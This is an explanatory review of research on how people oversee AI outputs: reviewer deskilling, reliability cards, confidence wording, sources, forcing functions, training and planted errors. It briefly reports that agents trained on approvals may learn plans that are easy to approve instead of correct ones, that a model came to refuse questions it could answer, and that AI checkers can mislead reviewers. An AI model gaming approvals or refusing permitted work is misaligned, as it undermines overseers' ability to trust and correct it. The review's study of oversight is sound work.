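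Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the skills reviewers need. This harm lasts longer than fatigue because a break does not restore lost skills. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to step in when the machine fails, often on the hardest cases.

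According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents make this problem worse. Users must pursue their own goals while following a fast stream of plans, commands and results. They cope with shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests, and get less practice at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives. As those skills fade, they approve more work they haven't properly examined. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve instead of plans that are right.

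Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws mainly on research into other uses of automation and AI, and does not measure anyone's skill before and after a period of overseeing agents. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people overseeing an agent have to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. That is a good reason to think oversight of agents is hard, but it doesn't establish that practice makes people worse at it.

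Some of the best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

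The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. The patients may have differed, and the doctors may have been more rushed, because the centres were busier afterwards, with nearly 1,400 examinations in total, counting those done with AI. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have formed a habit of waiting for the AI to point things out, which they might soon unlearn.

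Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors found growths by themselves. An overseer needs that ability when the AI misses something, but the study did not test whether doctors became worse at catching the AI's misses or dismissing its false alarms. Programmers might lose more skill than the doctors did, because a doctor using AI still performs the examination, while someone supervising a coding agent may stop writing code altogether. But reading a lot of code could itself be good practice for reviewing it. Researchers could test this directly by giving programmers code with known errors to review before and after several months of supervising agents, and comparing them with colleagues who kept writing their own code.

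## Trials of interface changes

Developers can change what reviewers see on their screens more quickly than reviewers can rebuild lost skills. Researchers have tested changes such as showing how reliable a system is on each task and hiding its answer until the person has given their own. Several made people accept fewer wrong answers, but few clearly helped them tell wrong answers from right ones.

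### Reliability cards and contrasting replies

In Gans's model, users gain a good deal from seeing how reliable a system is on each task. In *Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"*, Welsch (2026) tested a practical version of this in an experiment with 917 people and 12 planning and organising problems. Everyone worked with an AI assistant, and one group had nothing else. A second group also saw a reliability card for each task, which described how dependable the assistant is on that task, whereas the usual notice says only that it can make mistakes. A third group saw contrasting replies to compare, a fourth had pause points, and a fifth had a period of reflection after each problem.

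The cards and the contrasting replies both made people's estimates of performance more accurate and reduced overconfidence. They also widened the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers across the problems. But Welsch could not establish that this difference widened within individual problems, or that people solved the problems better.

A card can easily produce this mixed result. Suppose 100 people try an easy problem and 90 get it right, and 100 try a hard problem and 40 get it right. If everyone is 65% confident in every answer, confidence is unrelated to correctness. If cards then lead people to be 90% confident on the easy problem and 40% on the hard one, average confidence becomes 75% for right answers and 47% for wrong ones. Yet on the hard problem, the 40 people who are right are no more confident than the 60 who are wrong, because the card helps people judge how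 hard a problem is but not whether their own answer is right.

That knowledge is still useful to a reviewer who has to choose what to check. It may have failed to improve the planning because people had no better alternative. Marvin's partners could press a button to get the right label, but someone who learns that an assistant is bad at scheduling still has to produce a schedule. The study could also have missed a modest improvement, since each of the five groups had only about 180 people, assuming equal sizes.

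An interface can show several of a model's replies to the same request, so that differences between them warn the user of a possible mistake. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently. Comparing several attempts should therefore expose some of their mistakes, but not those the model makes every time.

### Where the figure on a card comes from

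A developer needs tasks with known answers to put a reliability figure on a card. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems, giving it an estimated reliability of 0.40 as a planner. The true rate could plausibly be between 30% and 50%. A card for a narrower kind of task would be more useful, but its figure would be less certain unless the developer ran many more tests. For example, if GPT-4 succeeded on four of only ten problems, the true rate could plausibly be between about 17% and 69%.

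The right figure also depends on the system's job. An AI that checks other work needs two figures, one for how often it accepts bad work and one for how often it rejects good work. If other software corrects a model's output before the reviewer sees it, the reviewer needs a figure for the whole system. A developer who wants to measure the model itself has to record the original output.

Test problems may not resemble the user's own. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that developers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use. Tests designed to find faults are poor evidence of this kind of reliability because they concentrate on cases likely to go wrong. A representative sample of ordinary work may reveal fewer new faults, but it is better evidence of what a user will experience. A card based on one company's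 planning problems could therefore mislead the staff of another.

A developer can also describe in words where a system fails. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI errors, cites a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three domains. Blanchard and colleagues call this approach promising but say the evidence is still limited.

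### Wording that matches the model's confidence

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, so a developer can see how strongly it favoured its answer to a multiple-choice question. The reader sees only the prose, which may sound just as sure when another answer was almost as probable.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed each participant a model's answers to 40 questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, and asked how likely each answer was to be right (UC Irvine, 2025). Participants consistently overestimated the answers' reliability, and the model's standard explanations did not help them judge it.

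The researchers then reworded the explanations to express more doubt when the model's internal confidence was lower. Blanchard and colleagues report that this narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that it also helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A uniformly modest tone might also have narrowed the gap, but it would not have helped people tell which answers were right, because the wording would not have varied between answers.

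Showing only a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right takes less text than an explanation and may help people catch more of its mistakes, but the evidence is inconclusive. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 37.5% of a model's mistakes when they saw only the estimate and 16.2% when they saw a fluent explanation. The first version of their paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". A revision in August 2026 dropped that title and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support tested were not statistically significant (p = .055).

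### Disclaimers, highlighting and unstated answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three designs in one experiment. They asked 400 online workers to answer two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of two jars. The workers answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

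One group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw advice that ended with a disclaimer telling people to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw uncertain words highlighted in red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37%, or in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The last group saw an argument or calculation that led towards an answer without stating it, so they had to work out what GPT-4o was recommending.

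On the reasoning questions, people were right 36% of the time before the advice and 46% after it. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the better of their own answer and GPT-4o's. None of the designs significantly improved accuracy. Highlighting and unstated answers made people reject significantly more bad advice, but people also seemed to reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer improved Bo and colleagues' overall measure of appropriate reliance, which is

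(share of good advice followed) / (share of bad advice followed)

This ratio can rise even if people's judgement doesn't improve. In the signal detection example, both reviewers had a d′ of 1. The ordinary reviewer accepted 69% of right outputs and 31% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.2, while the more suspicious reviewer accepted 50% and 16%, a ratio of 3.2. The disclaimer's result is more convincing than a higher ratio alone would be, because people followed more of the good advice as well as less of the bad. But each group gave only about 200 answers to the reasoning questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

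None of the designs, including the disclaimer, improved appropriate reliance on advice in the jar task. People's estimates were off by an average of 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it. Keeping the better of the two numbers every time would have cut the average error to 29.0%. Leaving the answer unstated helped people resist bad advice, but it took them significantly longer to use and, on the most sensitive measure, made them ignore more good advice. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice.

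Highlighting worked better in an experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in which people searched for information with a language model. Blanchard and colleagues describe the task as choosing between cars. Colour-coded highlighting helped people notice errors and make better decisions, and did not affect the other outcomes the researchers measured.

The kind of mistake may explain the difference. A wrong fact about a car is only a few words long and a user can look it up, while a bad argument may not contain any single doubtful word. The probabilities in Bo and colleagues' experiment also described GPT-4o's choice of words, which is not the same as its certainty about a claim. A model could give "big" and "large" similar probabilities but give a high probability to every word of a false premise.

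### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of explanations from those of sources. In their experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right on half of them. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. Theta gave either an answer alone or an answer with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

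| What Theta showed | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 |

People who saw only an answer followed wrong ones more often than right ones, which is why d′ was negative. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which improved discrimination.

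The explanations did not help much because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was, and it usually produced a fluent case either way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a user study of how evidence and explanations help people validate a model's fact-checking verdicts. It distinguishes explanations that seem plausible from those that faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence and hide how the model fails. Even a faithful explanation would have to reveal the mistake in a way the reader could recognise.

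Sources let people check Theta's answer against something outside the model. People opened at least one link in only about a quarter of cases, but 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. When Theta gave no explanation, sources added about 11 seconds per question if its answer was right and 30 seconds if it was wrong, perhaps because people spent time resolving conflicts. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

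The design that gives the most correct answers depends on how often the system errs. If people always behaved as they did in this experiment, and half of a system's answers were wrong, they would be right 53% of the time with sources and 48% with explanations. If only a tenth were wrong, they would be right 69% of the time with sources, 72% with explanations, and 74% with both. Explanations do better than sources in the second case because they make people accept more answers, even though people judge those answers less well. A company that measured only overall accuracy could easily choose the design that lets more errors through.

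Kim and colleagues' sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but not all citations are. Sohn (2025) cites findings that even an irrelevant citation can raise trust, and that about 25% of ChatGPT's citations do not support the answer. The physicians who used CORA usually deferred to a wrong answer if they thought one of its sources supported it, so a bad citation may do more harm than no citation.

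More detailed evidence can also overwhelm people. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that breaks a model's answer and its scientific sources into separate claims. It shows which of the answer's claims the sources support, which have no support, and what the answer leaves out. In a test, 26 researchers editing AI-written text trusted the model less with this interface than with ordinary citations, but they changed no more of the text. They found the extra detail helpful but said it cluttered the screen, and they were working under time pressure.

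The amount of editing is a crude measure of reliance, because a researcher who corrects one serious error may change fewer words than one who polishes every sentence. Still, the result shows that distrust does not always lead to more correction. This is a reason for caution about a Penn State study described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Verification tools made participants more sceptical of AI-generated information, but scepticism helps reviewers only if they mainly doubt wrong answers and act on those doubts.

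### Contradictions a reader can see

Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent.

None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this study a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, so a reader who relied on contradictions would miss most of the errors. The researchers also didn't assign the contradictions at random, so people may have found those three questions easier for other reasons. And the explanations were under 180 words long, while contradictions are much harder to see in a longer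 document, as the flawed analysis in Ma and colleagues' study showed.

Software could find some contradictions for the reader. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that link a chatbot's statements about data to the analysis steps behind them, with inconsistencies highlighted. For example, a chatbot might say that email brings in most visitors aged 45 to 70, although the analysis never selected that age group. In an experiment where every statement was correct, the citations led people to rate them as more accurate. This helps when the chatbot is right, but a general rise in trust would have produced the same result.

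### Deciding before seeing the advice

Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they can accept an answer. They may ask for the person's own decision first, impose a delay, or show the advice only on request. Buçinca and colleagues tested them in 2021 with AI suggestions about nutrition, some of which were wrong. The designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most.

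A design that people dislike may not last long in a workplace, where they can often switch it off or type nonsense to get past it. Deciding first also means doing much of the work twice, and it can make people too attached to their own answer, as may have happened in Berger's pooled datasets. The method therefore suits rare, serious decisions on which the reviewer is at least as good as the AI, but it is a poor fit for an agent that proposes hundreds of mostly correct changes a day.

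A reviewer can't write a whole report before reading the AI's version, so some designs ask for a smaller effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people look for errors in AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks. Participants received a prompt about the plan's assumptions, a "what if" prompt, both, or neither. They judged whether the work contained an error most accurately with the assumptions prompt and least accurately with the "what if" prompt, which produced lower accuracy than no prompt.

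The only statistically significant difference was between those two prompts, and it was small. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of question matters, but not that either prompt was better than no prompt. A prompt about assumptions directs people to something specific in the plan that could be wrong, while a hypothetical question may draw their attention away from it.

Most of this evidence is also short-term. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mainly tested cognitive forcing within single sessions. The finding that testers approved more dangerous commands after 50 requests suggests that a forced pause might also lose some of its effect after a few weeks.

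### When the cue fails where the model does

All these designs help only if the cue reflects how reliable the model is on each kind of output. The 100 outputs from the beginning included 80 of a strong kind, with 4 errors, and 20 of a weak kind, with 12 errors. If a warning marks the 20 weak outputs for the reviewer to check, the reviewer catches 12 errors. But if the warning is based on the model's confidence, and the model is most confident about the weak kind, it marks 20 strong outputs instead. The reviewer then catches only 1 error, fewer than the 3 that random checks would find, and the 80 unmarked outputs, which now look safe, contain the other 15.

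Good calibration on average doesn't prevent this. A model that gave each of those outputs an 84% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which ones to check. Researchers at Princeton University report that recent frontier models are noticeably better calibrated, but that their ability to distinguish the tasks they will solve from those they won't has improved only on some benchmarks.

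*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models of that time were overconfident about which tasks they could solve and remained overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Some, particularly Claude models, became much less overconfident after failures. But models that performed better were usually no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. *CARAT* (2026), a study of language models for materials science, found that training a model to recognise when it had too little information improved its average calibration. But the model was still highly confident in its wrong answers, and it refused more questions that it could have answered.

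An AI's confidence scores help people less when the scores are poorly calibrated. Cabitza's *Too Sure for Our Own Good* reports an experiment in which 184 people solved logic puzzles with AI advice and confidence scores. Well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%, compared with about 2% for poorly calibrated scores. The poorly calibrated scores also made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and to stick with their own answers when they shouldn't have.

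A second AI that checks the first has the same weakness, since its verdict is also a cue that may be wrong. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study in which researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute asked 416 people to check AI answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. People were right 62.5% of the time alone, and 61.7% or 64.5% with an AI assistant, depending on the assistant. But in cases the AI got wrong, people caught the mistake 36.7% of the time alone and only 20.6% with help. They did better with help when the AI was right, so their overall scores changed little.

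Cues from outside the model, such as test records and independent sources, don't depend on the model's ability to detect its own errors. They can still mislead reviewers if the tests are unrepresentative or the sources don't support the answer, but a developer can check for both problems before reviewers see the cues.

### Effects and costs of each design

| Design | Accepting wrong output (overreliance) | Rejecting right output (underreliance) | Main costs |
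|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability cards | Less overconfidence, but no established gain in performance | Unclear | Many tests on representative tasks |
| Contrasting replies | Less overconfidence, but no established gain in performance | Unclear | More text to read; misses consistent errors |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | People overestimated answers less and discriminated better | Unclear | Depends on the model knowing when it may be wrong |
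| Disclaimer | Fell on reasoning questions | Fell on reasoning questions | Cheap, but may fade with repetition |
| Highlighted words, reasoning questions | Fell | May have risen | People liked the advice less |
| Highlighted facts, product search | Fell | No harm found | None found in the experiment |
| Unstated answers | Fell | Rose on one measure for the jars | Significantly more time |
| Explanations | Rose from 78% to 83% | Fell from 33% to 22% | More confidence in wrong answers |
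| Sources | Fell from 78% to 68% | Fell from 33% to 27% | 11 to 30 seconds per question; needs good sources |
| Explanations and sources | Almost unchanged, 78% to 77% | Fell from 33% to 20% | More to read; more confidence in wrong answers |
| Claim-by-claim evidence | Trust fell, but people edited no more | Unclear | Cluttered screen and more mental effort |
| Deciding first and other forced thinking | Fell | Can rise if people cling to their first answer | Extra time; people dislike it |

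## Trials of training and disclosure

Reliability cards and similar cues inform reviewers about one output at a time. An organisation can also prepare reviewers before they start, by teaching them where a system fails or warning them about its risks. This takes more effort from reviewers than an on-screen cue, because they have to understand the lesson, remember it and recognise the cases it covers.

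### Lessons about where a model fails

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a method for choosing examples that teach people when to rely on an AI system. They assumed that people start with a rule of their own, such as using the AI whenever they feel unsure, and depart from it only on tasks that resemble an example they have studied. The method adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that would most improve people's decisions on similar tasks. If the tasks similar to each example all call for the same decision, the chosen examples produce at least 63% of the improvement that the best set of the same size would.

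The researchers tested the method on online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 studied nine examples. For each, they answered a question, learned whether they and the AI were right, compared two contrasting examples, and wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI. They then either answered each of 15 new questions themselves or left it to the AI without seeing its answer. A comparison group of 50 had no lessons but could see the AI's answers.

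The two groups did almost equally well, scoring 58.2 and 57.6 out of 100, so the lessons helped about as much as seeing the AI's answer. Workers with lessons did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). The AI alone would have scored 46.7 on the full set, so these workers chose which questions to leave to it only slightly better than chance.

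Only 25 of the 50 workers wrote rules that matched the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Some of the other rules were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5. But careful readers probably write better rules and also answer more questions correctly, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave people rules for when to rely on an AI instead of having them work the rules out. The researchers first recorded how people did a task with and without the AI. An algorithm then found groups of similar cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in plain words, such as clear highways at night. In each lesson, people tried a case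 and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the group's description, how accurate people and the AI were on it, and advice to use or ignore the AI. They repeated any lesson they got wrong.

In one of the study's two tasks, people decided whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5's answers and explanations. During the tasks, some people saw the advice to use or ignore the AI, with or without the lessons. The table gives each group's accuracy.

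| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and advice during the task | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised people's accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more right answer in 20. People and the AI were about equally accurate, so a uniform change in how much people relied on it would have left them at around 79%. Their score of 82.6% suggests that they became better at judging when to use the AI, or better at reading blurred photos. Another group practised with feedback but never saw the descriptions, and reached 80.4%. The 2.2-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance, so practice with feedback may account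 for much of the gain.

The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already helped, because they often expressed doubt when the model could not answer. The advice during the task may have done harm, though the drop from 75.0% to 69.8% was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Everyone in the traffic-light study, including people who got no lessons, saw a card showing that the AI was right on 90% of photos with more than five traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four, and 86% of those with none. But people could use these figures only if they already knew whether the photo contained a traffic light, which was the question they had to answer. A useful lesson has to describe where the AI makes mistakes using features that a reviewer can see before answering, such as the weather or the type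 of road.

### Short descriptions of a model's behaviour

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested simpler descriptions shown during the task. They recruited 225 online workers, each of whom labelled 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or pictures of birds. Some worked alone, some had an AI that they believed was 90% accurate, and some also saw descriptions of its weaknesses. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items from two groups on which it was designed to be weak. The descriptions appeared with those ten items and gave the AI's accuracy on that type of item, or how often it confused two categories.

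People with these descriptions were significantly more accurate overall on the hotel reviews and the birds than people who had no AI. They did not significantly outperform people who had the AI without descriptions on any of the three tasks. These results are more modest than those given in a review mentioned earlier, which credits the descriptions with success in all three tasks.

The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, and adding the descriptions prevented that drop. On the hotel reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference to how people did on the items that included them. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know what to do with the warning.

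That task had a simple solution because a review could only be genuine or fake. If an AI is right 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Accepting the AI's labels on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversing them on the other ten would have given 26 right answers out of 30, or 87%. Participants scored below the 73% they would have reached by copying the AI every time. A description would probably help more if it also told reviewers what to do.

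The descriptions did not change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. So with the woodpeckers, people resisted more of the AI's errors without thinking less of it overall.

### General lessons about AI

General AI literacy training covers how language models work, why they make mistakes and how to use them sensibly, but not which tasks a particular model does badly. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short text of this kind on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The students worked on eight mathematics puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them. One group first spent about four minutes reading about ChatGPT's workings, limitations and proper use, while the other read only a brief introduction.

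| Group | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 81% | 56% | 0.7 |
| AI literacy text | 63% | 49% | 0.4 |

The d′ values are calculated from the published averages. The text made students reject right advice significantly more often. They also accepted wrong advice less often, but that difference was well within chance. With so few students, the lower d′ could also be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that the text helped students tell right advice from wrong.

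Taking longer to decide did not seem to help either, because students who did so were more likely to reject advice whether it was right or wrong. Even when students rejected wrong advice, they found the right answer in fewer than a third of cases.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce overreliance. In one, by Chiang and Yin, the text warned people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. This warning was closer to a lesson about where a system fails than to a general explanation of how it works.

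A longer course with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they used a language model to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out important information, which made a poor answer likely.

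Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts and 74.4% of the complete ones, compared with 66.7% and 79.2% in classes that had not. This gives a d′ of about 0.6 with the workshop and 0.4 without it, though the study could not rule out that the workshop had only made pupils readier to reject prompts of both kinds. The evidence that it improved their judgement of the answers was firmer. Pupils' accuracy in judging answers differed more between complete and incomplete prompts in the workshop group, and Clerc and colleagues interpret this as better evaluation.

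After accepting an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. Their final answers also scored modestly higher. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also had to leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test.

The workshop included practice and the Estonian text did not, but they also differed in length and age group, so the two studies cannot show which difference mattered. Practice is a plausible reason, because the pupils tested their judgements and saw the results. The prompting overview for management consultants was also general, and it may have made their answers worse.

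### Practice on planted errors

Reviewers of a good system seldom get this kind of practice at work, because they see few errors and may never hear about those they miss. Airport screeners have a similar problem, since very few bags contain weapons. One remedy is threat image projection, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and then shows screeners whether they caught them.

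Experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues help explain why this might work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A follow-up study in 2007 found that rarity shifted people's criterion, making them less willing to report a target, but did not change their sensitivity. Short retraining sessions with many targets and full feedback improved the criterion, and the improvement lasted through periods when targets were rare.

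Planted errors in AI output might therefore make reviewers more willing to reject work without making them better at telling good work from bad. At an airport, this is clearly worthwhile, because an unnecessary bag search takes a few minutes and a missed bomb can kill many people. When most of the reports or code under review are good, the time lost to false alarms could outweigh the benefit of catching more errors. Feedback could also improve reviewers' ability to tell good work from bad if the planted errors resemble the system's own and reviewers can learn what they have in common. If the planted errors look artificial, reviewers may learn only to recognise those.

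Because the organisation knows the right verdict on planted errors, it can also measure how many its reviewers catch, which it can't do from approval records alone. Anthropic planted a dangerous command to measure its testers' vigilance, though not to train them.

If a system makes 2 errors in 100 outputs, adding 9 faulty outputs would bring the total to 11 errors in 109, or about 10%. For a reviewer who catches about half of the planted errors, estimating the catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 planted errors, and so about 1,200 outputs in total. An organisation could get an answer sooner by pooling results from several reviewers, but it would not know which of them needed more training. It would also have to remove every planted error after the review, including those that a reviewer had approved.

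### Warnings about risk

Most chatbots carry a brief notice that AI can make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings help people who ask language models about their health. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual notice or a series of cards that each explained a particular risk and gave an example of a bad answer. Some cards dealt with risks specific to health, and some people also saw cards about how language models produce such errors. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

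The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect (d = −0.45). Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones did. But people with cards were no more confident about deciding when to use a language model for health questions. Their confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for people who saw only the usual notice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explaining why the errors occur did not raise confidence either.

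People's written comments suggest a reason. Many concluded that they should be careful and check important information, but rarely said what they would check or how. The cards described kinds of failure without giving people a way to recognise them.

Confidence is an imperfect measure of success because people can be confident and wrong. Among people who saw only the usual notice, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards brought their trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed people, which may well be an improvement. Confidence rose only among people who already knew more. But Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with only two questions and treated these comparisons as exploratory. They also did not test how people judged right and wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether the cards helped people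 rely on the models more appropriately.

The effects of the cards varied with the task. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a language model to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with an impairment. They made no clear difference to preferences for emotional companionship, where people favored the language model throughout.

An Australian trial produced more selective caution by teaching people which health questions not to ask ChatGPT. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* analysed responses from 592 adults without a university education. Some first saw a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. All participants rated how likely they were to ask it lower-risk questions and higher-risk ones, which would usually need a clinician's interpretation. For the higher-risk questions,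 the average rating was 3.12 out of 5 without the material, 2.69 with the images and 2.42 with the animation. The material did not change people's intention to ask the lower-risk questions.

This is the pattern one would hope for, although people stated only what they intended to do. The material also separated questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do, rather than by how well ChatGPT answers them.

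Simply urging people to be sceptical seems to help less. TRR 318, a German research centre that studies explainable AI, reports two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI. The researchers made the advice worse as the task went on, yet a call for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it.

### Exposing one model's limitations

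A warning can also describe the weaknesses of a particular system. Ventura and colleagues tested such a warning with 418 people in the UK and a real AI model that assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. People rated 15 of the model's predictions, each shown with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction.

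The five groups received different information before they started. One saw no examples, one saw examples of confident predictions, one saw examples of unconfident predictions, and one saw both. The fifth group also saw both, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a good deal, even though the lesion was the same.

The examples alone had little effect. Compared with seeing no examples, learning about the weakness affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the model's performance, but not their trust in the system as a whole. For ratings of trust in individual predictions, the effect appeared with three of six measures of the model's performance, and for estimates of accuracy, with four of six. Ventura and colleagues call the differences inconsistent and say their prediction that this disclosure would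 work best was only partly confirmed.

How well people's trust ratings matched performance depended far more on which 15 cases they saw than on what they had learned beforehand. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation, and the information for only about an additional 3%. The ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, perhaps because people were not told which predictions were right.

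The disclosure also gave people little to act on. It revealed that the model could be unstable but not which lesions it was likely to misjudge. To act on the disclosure, a reviewer would need to rotate or brighten the photograph and see whether the prediction changed, which the study's fixed displays did not allow.

### What system cards tell a reviewer

AI companies often release a new model with a system card, a document that describes their tests of the model's abilities and safety. Developers who share models on the website Hugging Face can publish a shorter document called a model card. These documents would be a natural place to describe where a model fails, but Zhou and colleagues cite research that found only 17.4% of Hugging Face's model cards had a completed section on bias, risks and limitations.

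Even a complete card may contain little information about the task at hand, because benchmark scores are averages over tasks that may not resemble the reviewer's own. Safety results can help an organisation decide whether to adopt a model, but a reviewer can't tell from a low overall rate of bad behaviour which piece of work to check.

Results broken down by type of task are more useful. For example, OpenAI's estimates for its coding agents would give a reviewer good reason to check all the serving code before checking the agents' monitoring of training runs. But the estimates wouldn't show which monitoring tasks had failed. The reviewer would need evidence from the work itself, which could come from the agent's own report.

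### When a model reports its own obstacles

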